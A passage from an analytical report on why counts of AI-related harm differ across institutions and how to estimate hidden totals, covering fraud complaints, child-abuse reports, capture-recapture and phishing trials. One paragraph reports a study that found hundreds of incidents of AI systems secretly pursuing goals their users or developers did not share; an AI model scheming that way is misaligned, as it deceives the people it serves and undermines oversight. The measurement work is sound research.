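The table compares the six cases. Chatbots and self-harm take up two rows because incident databases and OpenAI count such different things.

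| Case | Institution | Unit counted | What it cannot see | Reason to count more | Reason to count less | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud complaints | FBI | Complaints that mention AI | Unreported fraud; AI that victims didn't notice | More leads on new schemes | Almost none | Too low, though some complaints involve no AI |
| Bank fraud | British banks | Authorised scams, with or without AI | The call, chat or advert behind the payment | Supports the case for making technology companies pay | Many recorded cases lead to a refund | Too low for scams; no AI count at all |
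| Child-abuse reports | NCMEC and the platforms | Reports with the AI box ticked | Images made on home computers | Fines for not reporting, none for mistaken reports | Cost of checking; embarrassment | Far too high for reports, too low for AI-made files |
| Cyberattacks | Anthropic | Banned accounts | What users did elsewhere or afterwards | Shows vigilance and a capable product | Every case is a failed safeguard | Unknown for attacks; too low for misuse |
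| Chatbots and self-harm | Incident databases | Events in the news | Cases that no family or lawyer made public | A fuller catalogue | Editors' time | Too low |
| Chatbots and self-harm | OpenAI | Users at risk; poor test answers | What happened to the users | Shows improvement over older models | Lawsuits | Too high if read as injuries |
| Incident laws | Regulators | Events that meet the legal definition | Everyday harms; small developers | Fines for companies that don't report | Companies' legal risk; fear of a flood of reports | Far too low |

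The errors in an institution's count seem to depend more on what it counts than on its interests. The FBI and the databases' volunteer editors have little to gain from a low count, but they still miss most of the harm. Counts of reports and test answers can greatly exceed the number of injuries, because they include cases where nobody was hurt. This suggests that blind spots explain more of the differences than incentives do, but the institutions differ in too many other ways to be sure.

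Changes over time are a better test of which explanation matters more. If blind spots explain most of the differences, an institution's figure should change when it gains a new detector or form field, even if its interests stay the same. If incentives explain most of them, the figure should change when liability, refunds or reporting duties change, even if detection stays the same.

### New labels and new detectors

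The FBI's AI label shows the effect of a blind spot almost in isolation. According to PPC Land, 22,364 complaints became visible once the bureau stopped folding AI cases into its general fraud categories. Nobody's liability had changed, and victims hadn't become better at recognising AI. The label still misses cases where the victim didn't realise AI was involved, such as when a woman believed a cloned voice was her grandson's.

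Amazon's scans of its training data show how much the number of reports can depend on a detector's settings. Amazon AI Services sent 1.1 million reports about such data, compared with about 12,000 from all other companies. The law can't explain this gap, because all large American platforms face the same reporting law and fines. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic told Bloomberg that they also search their training data, according to The Star, and Anthropic had found nothing to report. Amazon may have scanned more material, but its loose matching threshold is the likelier explanation, since the company says that the threshold produced a high percentage of false positives. Incentives may still explain why Amazon chose that threshold and reported every match.

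Researchers can also detect incidents without any institution's help. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for AI systems that secretly pursue goals their users or developers don't share. They argue that databases built on news reports tend to miss technical incidents, so they collected 183,420 transcripts that people had posted on X as screenshots or links. They found 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. The AI Incident Database had collected 1,460 incidents of all kinds since it began. Their criteria are looser, because an AI agent that merely ignores an instruction can qualify, but their method finds incidents that news reports miss.

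Shaffer Shane and colleagues also checked whether growing public interest could explain their results. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold, so incidents rose about 2.9-fold relative to those posts. That could mean AI systems were behaving worse, or only that more people were using agents.

### New duties and refunds

The 2024 law that required American platforms to report child sex trafficking and online enticement is the closest thing to a test of how incentives affect reporting. In 2025, trafficking reports rose by 323% and enticement reports by 158%, to 1.4 million, according to NCMEC. Most of these reports don't involve AI. The crimes are very unlikely to have grown that fast, so the new requirement probably explains much of the increase.

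The duty to report may not explain the whole increase. Reports that came directly from victims, who have no such duty, also more than doubled. Trafficking reports also rose over two years, roughly tripling in 2024 and then more than quadrupling in 2025, whereas a duty to pass on what companies already knew should produce a single jump once they comply. Some platforms may have complied late, and others may have started looking harder, especially after NCMEC published guidelines for them in 2024.

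Reported ransomware losses can be too low even when victims know what happened. The FBI received 3,611 ransomware complaints for 2025 with reported losses of $32 million, or about $9,000 each. Some organisations file a complaint but leave out their loss, perhaps to avoid embarrassment, which the FBI says makes the total "artificially low". The FBI's definition also lowers the figure because it normally excludes lost business, staff time and the cost of outside help.

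Britain's refund rules for authorised push payment (APP) scams changed incentives on a much larger scale. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the payments regulator, compared scams in 2023 with those in the first year after the rules began in October 2024. It treated the months in between as a transition because banks were already preparing. Frontier Economics also surveyed and interviewed payment firms.

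The monthly value of scams on the main transfer system was about 21% lower after the change, equivalent to £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from around 40,000 a month to 35,000. Some victims had not yet come forward when Frontier Economics collected its data in December 2025, so the real fall may be smaller.

Detection improved at the same time, so this is not a clean test of incentives. Banks tightened their checks, a new law gave them longer to hold suspicious payments, and more firms began checking that the payee's name matched the account. The refund rules also applied to all the banks at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with.

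Frontier Economics' best evidence that the rules mattered is that fraud fell most at the firms with the highest rates beforehand. Some firms certainly had more reason to change than others. According to the technical volume of its evaluation, banks in a voluntary refund scheme repaid 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, while banks outside it, excluding TSB, which guaranteed refunds, repaid 17%. However, firms often improve after an unusually bad year anyway, so the larger falls at the firms with the highest rates are weaker evidence than they seem.

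The rules seem to have had little effect on whether victims reported scams. Research by the regulator, the PSR, found that 49% of victims hadn't tried to get a refund and that 71% of respondents were unaware of the policy. Frontier Economics found no evidence that changes in customers' behaviour had affected the reported level of fraud. The new incentive probably reduced fraud rather than changing how much of it banks heard about.

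UK Finance nevertheless recorded higher losses in 2025 because it dates a scam by when the bank closed the case, whereas Frontier Economics dates it by when the scam happened. If someone lost money to a fake investment in 2023 and realised it in 2025, UK Finance would count the loss in 2025 and Frontier Economics would count it in 2023. This difference in dating has nothing to do with blind spots or incentives.

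### Two gaps in the same European law

European privacy law generally restricts companies from scanning private messages, but a temporary exemption has allowed them to look for child-abuse material. Companies have twice lacked a clear legal basis for this scanning, once before the exemption existed and once after it expired. Scanning became legally riskier both times, but the results were very different.

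The first gap began in late 2020. Reports from accounts in the EU fell by 58% in 18 weeks, according to IWF's *EU Failure on Child Safety*. Thorn, a nonprofit that makes detection tools, gives the same percentage, but for the fall in files over a year. Thorn explains that the numbers fell because some companies stopped scanning, although many accepted the legal risk and continued.

The exemption expired on 3 April 2026 and returned on 31 July. Germany's federal police had warned that reports would fall drastically. But Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* ("Still masses of tips about child abuse"), found in June that the police were still receiving more than 500 reports a day from NCMEC. The number had dipped slightly, but the police could not link the dip to the change in the law. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had kept scanning on other legal grounds.

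Reports fell by more than half when some companies switched off their scanners, but hardly changed when the largest companies left theirs on. The comparison is rough because the 2026 figures cover one country and only the first months of the gap. The sources also take sides. The IWF campaigns for a permanent law, and the number it uses to show the harm done by such gaps comes from 2020. Meister writes for a digital-rights news site and argues that the exemption is unnecessary.

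Legal risk contributed to the first gap because it led some companies to stop scanning, which changed how much harm they could see and count. Incentives may be affecting banks' records of AI use in a similar but slower way, since a blind spot can last for years when nobody gains from removing it. The refund rules made scams expensive enough for banks to improve their defences, but UK Finance still has no category for AI, probably because knowing that a scam used AI would rarely change who pays.

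### When everything changes at once

This kind of comparison isn't possible for the rising risk ratings in Anthropic's study of cyberattacks, because the company's detection methods, its models and its users' habits all changed during the year. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic has since updated its classifiers to catch the highest-risk users, so the next study's sample will probably contain more of them even if attackers do nothing new.

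OpenAI's moderation figures are just as hard to interpret. Trout and colleagues averaged three of the company's series, covering complaints it received, content it acted on, and material it reported to NCMEC. The average grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the measured rate per message fell slightly. The true rate may have fallen more, because companies that invest more in detection find more violations. It may also have fallen less, if OpenAI narrowed its criteria.

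Trout and colleagues also had to exclude one bulk action that made up more than 80% of the moderation measures OpenAI took on its own initiative in 2024. The company had withdrawn a feature called "discoverable links", and its systems recorded the removal of the links as moderation. Including those entries would have shown a large drop in 2025 unrelated to users' behaviour.

California's incident law could provide a cleaner test, because its reporting requirement took effect on a known date. But the state's first summary isn't due until 2027, and there will be no earlier count to compare it with.

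The FBI's count and the incident databases therefore fit the blind-spot explanation best. The number of child-abuse reports depends on both detection tools and reporting duties. In banking, the refund rules probably changed the amount of fraud but didn't remove the blind spot about AI. The evidence doesn't settle which explanation fits cyberattacks, OpenAI's figures or incident laws.

### Hidden harm and inflated AI

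Many investigators and security firms think that the recorded cases are a small part of a much larger total, because victims stay silent or don't notice the AI, and companies don't disclose their failures. The FBI has said that its AI figures could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and SecureWorld treats the same figures as a minimum. Trout and colleagues expect news-based databases to miss a growing share of incidents as AI failures become too ordinary to report. Greater public attention has the opposite effect, but they suspect that under-reporting has a much larger one.

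Sceptics reply that people who sell defences, or who want attention or investment, exaggerate AI's part in crime. Hughes and colleagues call such warnings "criti-hype". Sceptics also expect change to be slow for an economic reason, which is that dull work such as managing customers and getting the money out often limits a criminal business. A chatbot that writes code faster doesn't help much if code was already cheap and laundering the proceeds is the hard part.

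Both readings can be true of the same number. Suppose that 1,000 people in a region lose money to scams that used AI. Fifty of them complain to the police, and 20 of those mention AI. Another 40 people mention AI in complaints about scams that didn't use it, perhaps because the criminals were selling an imaginary AI trading bot, so the police record 60 AI-related complaints. A sceptic who investigates those complaints will find that two-thirds of the scams didn't use AI, while someone who could question every victim would find almost 17 times as many cases as the police recorded.

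iTnews illustrates both problems in a single article. It passes on the FBI's warning that the figures may be too low, but it also describes $632 million of investment losses as "confirmed" to be AI-assisted fraud. The FBI's label requires only that the complaint mention AI.

Attempts are even easier to overcount than losses, because no victim has to come forward and a false alarm looks the same as a correctly detected attack. A fraud-software company could report far too many AI attacks in the same year that the police record far too few AI-enabled thefts. These errors don't cancel out, because the company is counting attempts and the police are counting thefts.

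Errors within a single count can cancel out, which may only hide them. In the example, 50 victims of AI-enabled scams complained and the police recorded 60 AI-related cases, so the total looks about right. But only 20 of those 60 cases involved scams that used AI. An officer using the case files to plan a public warning would learn mostly about fake trading bots and very little about cloned voices.

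## Combining incomplete counts into an estimate of total harm

If a region had 1,000 real AI scams and its police force has only 20 on file, the force can't find the other 980 by studying its own records. It needs outside information and an assumption about how that information relates to the cases it missed. Analysts have four main methods for estimating the total. Each works well under the right conditions but can be off by a large factor when its assumption is wrong.

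### Defining the event and finding the floor

Two lists are comparable only if they count the same thing. Mengesha and colleagues put every question into one form: among a given group with a given opportunity to be harmed, how many harms of one kind occur in a given period? For example, they ask how many Americans, among those state or local police arrested after facial-recognition software produced a lead, were wrongly arrested each year because the software had misidentified them. This wording settles many disputes in advance about whom to count. It excludes people whom officers questioned and let go, and people misidentified by a witness rather than by the software.

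A question can also be too narrow. A search for teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help will also turn up adults who died and teenagers who survived. Mengesha and colleagues suggest revising the question if these near matches greatly outnumber the exact ones.

The analyst then removes duplicates and counts the separate cases. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had documented ten wrongful arrests of this kind by the end of 2024, two of them in 2022. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database and found six entries for 2022, with one wrongful arrest each. If all six are genuine, there were at least six wrongful arrests that year. The ACLU's two cases may be among those six, so the analyst can't add the counts to get eight. If the analyst can match names across the lists, the minimum is the number of distinct people on either list. Otherwise,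 it is the count from the longer list.

The model found six entries for 2024 but estimated they covered between 15 and 71 wrongful arrests. Those estimates can't be included in a minimum count because nobody has identified the people arrested. A minimum count is also invalid if its entries are wrong, as almost all of Amazon's million child-abuse reports were.

Even a sound minimum count may be far below the total. Seven federal agencies had run about 60,000 facial-recognition searches by April 2023. State and local police run most such searches, and nobody keeps a systematic record of how many. With a handful of known wrongful arrests a year and at least tens of thousands of searches, Mengesha and colleagues concluded that they couldn't estimate the total number of wrongful arrests or say whether it was rising.

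### Correcting the count with a survey

A survey can reach victims who never reported a crime. The Crime Survey for England and Wales interviews people face to face about crimes they experienced in the past year. The October 2026 edition of *Crime in England and Wales*, from the UK's Office for National Statistics, estimates that there were 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026. Dividing this by the number of recorded frauds gives a multiplier for scaling up other counts. It is difficult to decide which frauds count as "recorded", because the national system, Report Fraud, combines three streams.

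| What counts as recorded | Reports, year to June 2026 | Survey frauds per report |
|---|---|---|
| Reports made directly to Report Fraud | 348,944 | 13 |
| The same, plus cases from Cifas, an industry body | 754,934 | 6 |
| The same, plus information reports from UK Finance | about 1.75 million | 2.6 |

The multiplier of 13 best matches victims' own reports. Cifas and UK Finance pass on cases in which a member organisation was the victim, but the survey doesn't cover crimes against businesses. UK Finance's reports rose by 79% in a year, mainly because it engaged more with its members, according to ONS. This lowered the multiplier on the table's broadest definition from about 3.3 to 2.6, even though the survey found more fraud than the year before.

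The match isn't perfect even for direct reports. The survey leaves out children under 16 and people in care homes and student halls. Its interviews ran from July 2025 to June 2026 and asked about the previous 12 months, so some of the frauds happened as early as July 2024.

City of London Police counted 956 fraud reports in 2025–26 in which the victim identified AI as a factor. Applying the multiplier of 13 gives an estimate of about 12,000, but this assumes that victims of AI-enabled fraud report it as often as other fraud victims do, which is doubtful. A separate ONS analysis of the year to March 2025 found that 70% of fraud victims who lost money lost less than £250, and only 1% lost £10,000 or more. The average loss in the 956 reports was about £10,000. People are more likely to report losses that large, so 13 is probably too high for AI-enabled fraud. The 4.8% complaint rate for American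 fraud victims has the same weakness.

The larger problem is that victims can't report AI they didn't notice. In the March 2025 survey, the victim had no contact with the offender in 79% of all frauds and in 90% of bank and credit account frauds. Someone who finds a strange payment on her card statement has no voice or message to judge. A criminal may have used a chatbot to write the email that tricked a shop into giving up its customers' card details, but she can't know that. Even victims who did have contact may have been fooled by a cloned voice, as the retired teacher was.

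Adding a question about AI to the survey would therefore find only people who noticed the AI but never reported the fraud. If the survey's estimate were 12,000 and one victim in five had noticed the AI, the true number would be 60,000; if one in 50 had noticed, it would be 600,000. Victims can't supply that share, but investigators could estimate it by starting with the criminals, for instance by seizing a gang's cloned recordings, tracing the people who heard them, and asking what they had thought at the time.

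Wrong guesses would also distort the survey's results. If victims mistakenly suspected AI in just 1% of the 4.5 million frauds, the survey would count 45,000 false cases, far more than the 12,000. It would be better to ask victims what happened, such as whether the caller sounded like someone they knew, and let an expert judge whether AI was involved.

Surveys are also poor at measuring rare events. The crime survey estimated that there were 54,000 robberies, reported or not, in the year to June 2026, but the police alone recorded 57,193 robberies of personal property. Part of the reason is that police records include children and tourists. ONS also warns that the survey finds so few robbery victims that its estimate fluctuates from year to year, and ONS prefers police data for robbery. A kind of AI fraud with 12,000 victims would be even harder for the survey to measure.

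### Estimating the missing cases from the overlap

Capture–recapture estimates how many cases are on no list from the overlap between two or more lists. Biologists use it to count animals. They mark the ones they catch, release them, and see how many in a later catch already have a mark. The simplest version is:

N = n1 × n2 / m

Here n1 and n2 are the lengths of two lists, m is the number of cases on both, and N is the estimated total.

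In an invented example, the police in one region record 120 victims of voice-clone scams in a year, a helpline records 90, and 30 people are on both lists. The police list therefore includes a third of the helpline's victims. If it also includes a third of all victims, there were 120 × 90 / 30 = 360 victims. The two lists name 180 different people, so another 180 would be on neither.

That estimate holds only if the police are as likely to know about a victim who called the helpline as about one who didn't. Dulce Rubio and Kennedy (2024), in *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity*, point out that two lists alone can't test this assumption of independence. Suppose police officers hand out the helpline's number, which doubles a victim's chance of calling it. A quarter of the victims known to the police called the helpline (30 of 120), so an eighth of the others did. Since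 60 victims unknown to the police called, there must be 480 victims unknown to the police, and 600 in all.

If victims who had been to the police were instead half as likely as other victims to call, perhaps because the police had already helped them, the total would be 240. The lists are identical in all three cases, so they can't show whether the total is 240, 360 or 600.

Public incident databases are dependent in a way that makes the estimate too low. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on substantially overlapping sources, mostly news. Harms covered in the news can get into both, but other harms will rarely get into either. Suppose there were 1,000 harms and newspapers covered 100 of them. If each database independently picks up 60 of those 100, about 36 will be in both, and the formula gives 60 × 60 / 36 = 100. This matches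 the number of harms in the news but misses the other 900. The large overlap makes the databases look nearly complete, but it only reflects their shared reliance on news.

Mistakes in the lists can also inflate the estimate. If misspelled names hide ten of the 30 matches between the police and helpline lists, the estimate rises from 360 to 540. False cases also raise it. If 30 of the 120 people on the police list had actually heard a human mimic, and none of them called the helpline, the correct estimate would be 90 × 90 / 30 = 270, not 360.

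#### What a third list adds

A third list can reveal dependence between the other two. Suppose a bank asks its fraud victims about the caller's voice and finds 200 cases of voice cloning. The table shows which of the 200 are also on the police and helpline lists.

| | On both the police and helpline lists | Police list only | Helpline list only | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to the bank | 10 | 30 | 20 | 140 |
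| Unknown to the bank | 20 | 60 | 40 | ? |

Of the bank's 200 cases, the police know of 40 and the helpline knows of 30. If the two lists were independent, about six cases would be on both (200 × 0.2 × 0.15). Ten are on both, which suggests that the police are sending victims to the helpline.

Analysts often handle such patterns with a log-linear model, which describes how being on one list changes the odds of being on another. Three lists produce eight possible patterns, from being on all three to being on none, and the model needs eight parameters to describe them fully. Only seven patterns are visible, so the analyst has to fix one parameter by assumption. Analysts usually assume that the link between any two lists is equally strong whether or not a case is on the third. In the example, being a police case would then raise the odds of being a helpline case by the same factor for the bank's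 customers as for everyone else. Under that assumption, the model estimates that 280 cases are on none of the lists, which makes the total 600.

Dulce Rubio and Kennedy show that a weaker assumption can be enough. Two lists might be independent only among the cases that the remaining lists missed, after allowing for characteristics such as age. If the police and helpline lists were independent among victims unknown to the bank, the empty cell would be 60 × 40 / 20 = 120 and the total 440. This is hard to believe here, because the two lists are linked among the victims the bank does know about. But the choice between 440 and 600 still depends on an assumption about people whom nobody has observed.

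Some cases are also easier to find than others. A victim who loses £50,000 is more likely to contact the police, the helpline and the bank than one who loses £50, so the lists overlap heavily on large losses and leave out small ones.

*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) combines incomplete records to estimate total deaths. It uses a database of shipwrecks and other deadly incidents at sea from 2014 to 2025, which contains 1,562 incidents and 25,712 deaths. Zens and Sigman sorted the sources for each incident into four lists: international organisations, governments, charities and the media. Their model divides incidents into hidden groups, each with its own chance of appearing on each list and its own typical death toll. It estimates a total of 2,170 to 2,952 incidents and 31,922 to 41,413 deaths. By these estimates,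 the database holds 53–72% of the incidents but 62–81% of the deaths, because small incidents were the most likely to go unrecorded.

Zens and Sigman don't treat the lists as independent, because journalists may repeat government press releases. They also point out that all four lists came through a single team, which compiles the database for the UN's migration agency. If the team already had a UN report of an incident, it may not have recorded a newspaper article about it. Missing overlaps like this would tend to raise the estimate, while incidents the team could never have heard about would lower it.

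Anyone who learns of a capsized boat can recognise it as a deadly incident, but people often can't tell that a cloned voice is AI. If 800 of 1,000 victims of voice cloning believe they spoke to a real relative, those 800 have almost no chance of appearing on any list of AI scams. Capture–recapture can at best estimate the 200 who noticed, and adding a fourth or fifth list wouldn't help.

### Comparing the trend in harm with the trend in exposure

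An analyst who can't estimate total harm may still be able to tell whether it is growing faster than exposure. Mengesha and colleagues built a model for this that uses estimates of harm and exposure in each of two periods, with an uncertainty factor for each estimate. For an estimate X with a factor u, they assume a 95% chance that the true value lies between X/u and X × u. For example, driverless cars covered an estimated 57 million miles in 2024, and a factor of 1.5 gives a range of 38 million to 86 million.

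The model describes the uncertainty in its harm estimate with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. This suits quantities that can't be negative and whose estimates might be off by a multiple. The true value is as likely to be twice the estimate as half of it. If an incident database provides a minimum, the model also discards any value below it. This matters only when the minimum is close to the estimate, which is rare. For example, six known cases barely constrain an estimate of 4 million bad chatbot responses.

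The model draws thousands of random combinations of the four values. It assigns each combination one of four labels, based on whether exposure rose and whether harm per unit of exposure rose.

| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

The model counts a change of less than about 5% as flat and treats the combination as unclassifiable. It also shifts weight to "unclassifiable" when the combinations show different directions for a trend. For driverless cars, with a factor of 1.1 for crashes and 1.5 for miles, it assigns 91% of the weight to "mitigating", 2% to "escalating" and 7% to "unclassifiable".

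The percentages are only as reliable as the uncertainty factors, which are the analyst's own guesses about how wrong the inputs might be. The result is sensitive to these guesses. If the mileage could be wrong by a factor of three, the same formulas would give "unclassifiable" a weight of about 56%.

As with any comparison of two periods, an error cancels out only if it is the same in both periods. The labels also don't measure scale. A harm can be labeled "mitigating" while the number of victims grows, as happened with bad chatbot responses about self-harm from 2024 to 2025.

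#### When the model abstains

Mengesha and colleagues have the analyst abstain if the top of an estimate's plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom, or if experts can't agree on a range. The researchers treat an abstention as a finding in its own right. Two of the questions they left unclassified are among those people most want answered.

An analyst estimating how many large financial firms suffer data breaches from AI-enabled cyberattacks could report either a fall of 57% or a rise of 40% from Verizon's breach counts. Verizon's investigators recorded 117 breaches at financial firms with 1,000 or more employees in the year to October 2024 and 50 in the following year. Over the same period, recorded breaches at financial firms of every size rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of those firms were of unknown size, so some may have been large, and the mix of organisations that send data to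 Verizon changes every year.

None of the data showed which attackers had used AI. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that practically all sophisticated attacks on the sector now involve some AI. That may be true, but the question then becomes one about sophisticated attacks in general. Exposure was just as hard to determine, because it should include failed and undetected attacks. Almost every incident Verizon recorded at large financial firms was a successful breach (96% in the later year). Large firms presumably handle failed attacks themselves and call in outside investigators only when they have lost data.

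The other question was how many US residents lose money to investment scams that use deepfakes. Mengesha and colleagues judged, with low confidence, that both the harm and the exposure were rising. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose about 1.5-fold from 2024 to 2025, and losses rose about 1.3-fold. To measure exposure, they needed the number of scam attempts that reached Americans, but they found only figures from security companies, which cover different places, years and kinds of attack. These included a fourfold worldwide rise in detected deepfakes from 2023 to 2024 and a 1,300% rise in deepfake fraud attempts at call centres from 2024 to 2025.

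They thought attempts were probably growing faster than losses. If so, the label would have been "mitigating", and the trend would have suggested that people were learning to spot the scams. They were still right to leave the question unclassified, because the attempts and losses came from different populations, and any ratio between them would have depended on which security company's figure they picked.

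### The incident-to-usage index

Trout and colleagues attempted a much broader comparison in July 2026, covering harm from all the most advanced AI models. They wanted a measure of AI harm comparable to road deaths per mile driven. From 2023 to 2025, their index of incidents rose 3.8-fold and their index of usage rose 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell to about 20% of the 2023 level.

The incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits about generative AI, a set of disclosures from OpenAI, and a set of disclosures from Anthropic that includes banned accounts. The usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models process, and companies' spending on access to models, which is given double weight.

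To test the result, Trout and colleagues removed one series at a time. The ratio fell in every case, so the decline does not depend on any single series. The final ratio ranged from 11% without ChatGPT's user numbers to 31% without the AI Incident Database.

The average is harder to interpret because it mixes reported harms, alleged harms and harms that a ban may have prevented. Trout and colleagues themselves call the index's validity weak.

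Averaging growth rates also gives the fastest-growing series the most influence, even if it contains few cases. Suppose news reports double, lawsuits triple, and bans rise 20-fold. The ordinary average is an 8.3-fold rise, while the geometric mean (the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together) is a 4.9-fold rise. Neither figure is a count of harms, and there is no factual basis for calling one of them correct.

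The company series are also missing much of their data for 2023. Anthropic reported no material to the child-abuse tipline that year and published no count of bans, and most of OpenAI's figures start in 2024. This is a problem because Trout and colleagues describe the index as a simple average of series that each start from their 2023 value. The published results can't all come from that method. If four series average 3.8, any two of them can average at most 7.6, but the incident index was 146 when Trout and colleagues removed the two public series, news reports and lawsuits. The series that begin after 2023 must have entered the average on some other scale.

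With an incident index of 146, the ratio rises more than sevenfold instead of falling. Trout and colleagues attribute this partly to the missing data, and they are surely right that incidents didn't multiply by 146. They also note that the ratio fell in the other 44 combinations they tried. But all 45 combinations reuse the same nine series, so they are far from 45 independent tests. The exception shows that the finding of a falling ratio depends on including at least one of the two public series. The companies' own figures can't support that finding for the full period, and OpenAI's figures show only a slight improvement relative to its number of messages from 2024 to 2025.

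The public series are the least able to keep up with rapid growth. Entries in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled over the two years, and lawsuits roughly tripled. If real incidents had risen 19-fold along with usage, newspapers would not have printed 19 times as many stories, and a small group of volunteers could not have catalogued them all. For the risk per use to have stayed constant, the share of incidents that reach the index would have had to fall by a factor of five, for example from 10% to 2%. That is a large drop in two years, but it isn't absurd for a technology that went from novelty to routine.

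The estimated rate of harm also depends on how usage is measured. Companies' spending on access to models grew 25-fold, and news-reported incidents per dollar of that spending fell to 9% of their 2023 level, but most recorded incidents involve consumers. Another measure, the amount of text that models process, is inflated by newer models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer and by Google's use of AI in ordinary searches, few of which give anyone a new opportunity to be harmed.

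The lead organisation, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, insures AI, and the index appears in a long report that argues for building an insurance market for AI agents. Evidence that AI is becoming more reliable helps that argument, because insurers avoid risks that look out of control. The report also warns that the worst incidents are becoming more severe, which gives customers a reason to buy cover. Both findings suit an insurer, which does best when customers fear a risk that is still steady enough to price. The many co-authors include academics and staff of AI companies, but they don't necessarily endorse every claim.

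The company's interest is a reason to check the index, and Trout and colleagues make that easy by publishing their sources, exclusions and failed test. Their finding that usage is rising substantially faster than recorded incidents is very probably true. They also suggest that the most advanced AI systems are, on the whole, becoming more reliable per unit of use. That may be right, but the index can't show it, because it may also be capturing a smaller share of incidents than before.

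### A procedure for an analyst

1. Write down the event, the people at risk, the place and the period. Decide whether a case counts when someone merely suspects AI.
2. Collect individual records, discard those that don't fit, and match the rest across lists. Publish the number of distinct cases as the floor.
3. Look for a survey of the same population. Take the multiplier from the most similar kind of harm and loss, and show the result for a higher and a lower one.
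4. Use capture–recapture only if the lists found their cases in different ways. Recalculate the total as if being on one list doubled, and then halved, the chance of being on the other.
5. Estimate separately how many victims could have noticed the AI. Without evidence on this, describe the result as harm that victims linked to AI.
6. For a trend, keep the sources and definitions the same in both periods, and choose a measure of exposure that covers the same people as the harm. Plot every series on its own before averaging any of them.
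7. If reasonable assumptions give totals more than 100 times apart, don't publish a total. If they disagree about whether the harm is rising, don't publish a trend. In either case, name the missing figure that would do most to narrow the range and the institution that could supply it.

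## From harm involving AI to harm that AI added

Even a perfect count of AI-enabled harm would not measure the misuse uplift, because some offenders would have done the same harm without AI. For example, a good human mimic would have fooled four of the six households that paid the hypothetical voice-cloning gang.

Let r be the loss that offenders caused with AI, divided by the loss that the same offenders would have caused without it. For the gang, r is 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. The part that would have happened anyway is 1/r of the loss, so AI added the remaining 1 − 1/r, which here is a third. For a whole category of crime:

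added loss = total loss × share involving AI × (1 − 1/r)

If r is 1, AI added nothing to the victims' losses, however much the criminals used it. For a newcomer who could not have stolen anything without AI, r is infinite and the whole loss counts as added. Most categories contain cases with different values of r, so the analyst has to average 1/r, weighted by losses. Suppose two gangs steal $1 million each, with an r of 1 for the first and 9 for the second. Averaging the two values of r gives 5, which implies that AI added 80% of the $2 million. But the gangs would have stolen $1.11 million without AI, so AI added only 44%.

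AI can raise r by making each attempt more convincing or by enabling more attempts, and the second effect is easy to miss. Suppose again that the gang automates its calls and twelve of 4,000 households pay, whereas the human mimic would have called 400 and fooled four. The gang makes ten times as many calls, but each is only 0.3 times as likely to succeed (0.3% instead of 1%), so r is 10 × 0.3 = 3. A researcher who measured only how convincing each call was would get 0.3 and conclude that AI had made the gang less effective.

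The formula also leaves out competition between criminals. If a gang that uses AI takes money from people who would otherwise have lost it to a rival, its r is high but the victims as a group are no worse off.

### Investment fraud, from $57 million to $3.6 billion

Americans reported $8.65 billion in investment fraud losses to IC3 for 2025. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $632 million of that, and cryptocurrency scams for about $7.2 billion. Nobody knows r for these crimes, so the values below are only illustrations.

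A low estimate is that AI added about $57 million of the $632 million, if it raised the criminals' takings by a tenth (r = 1.1). A high estimate is $3.6 billion, if all the cryptocurrency scams involved AI and it doubled the takings (r = 2).

| Losses treated as involving AI | Added if r = 1.1 | Added if r = 2 | Added if r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $632 million | $57 million | $316 million | $569 million |
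| $7.2 billion | $655 million | $3.6 billion | $6.5 billion |

The high estimate is about 63 times the low one. The share involving AI contributes a factor of 11 to this gap and r contributes a factor of 5.5, so the share matters more here, though it wouldn't for every range. Raising r from 1.01 to 1.1 multiplies the added loss by nine, but raising r from 2 to any higher value can at most double that loss. Someone confident that AI at least doubled the takings should therefore put any remaining effort into estimating the share.

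There is now some evidence that the share is high. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around the Southeast Asian compounds that run romance and investment scams. From late 2024 onwards, they asked 34 of the interviewees about AI, and all 34 said they had used ChatGPT in their daily work. The sample isn't random, since many interviewees came through charities and survivor networks, but the interviews are still better evidence than the FBI's complaints because the interviewees knew how the work was done.

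But the workers mainly used ChatGPT to polish their messages, translate them and draft replies. A gang that used it only to tidy up its English might have stolen almost as much without it. If nearly every scam involves some AI, the added loss depends almost entirely on r.

### Phishing trials

Researchers can measure part of r by sending some people messages made with AI and others messages made without it. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) did this with 7,741 employees of a German university. Their software searched the web for each target's email address, and small language models on the researchers' own hardware turned the results into a personal message, such as an invitation to a conference. Other employees got a personal email written by a human expert, a standard password-reset email written by a human,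 or a standard survey invitation written by AI.

The personal AI emails got clicks from 10.0% of recipients, compared with 24.2% for the human expert's personal emails, 4.1% for the human-written standard email, and 3.7% for the AI-written standard email. AI therefore made the click rate 2.4 times as high if the criminal would otherwise have sent the human-written standard email, but only 0.4 times as high if the criminal would otherwise have written to each person by hand.

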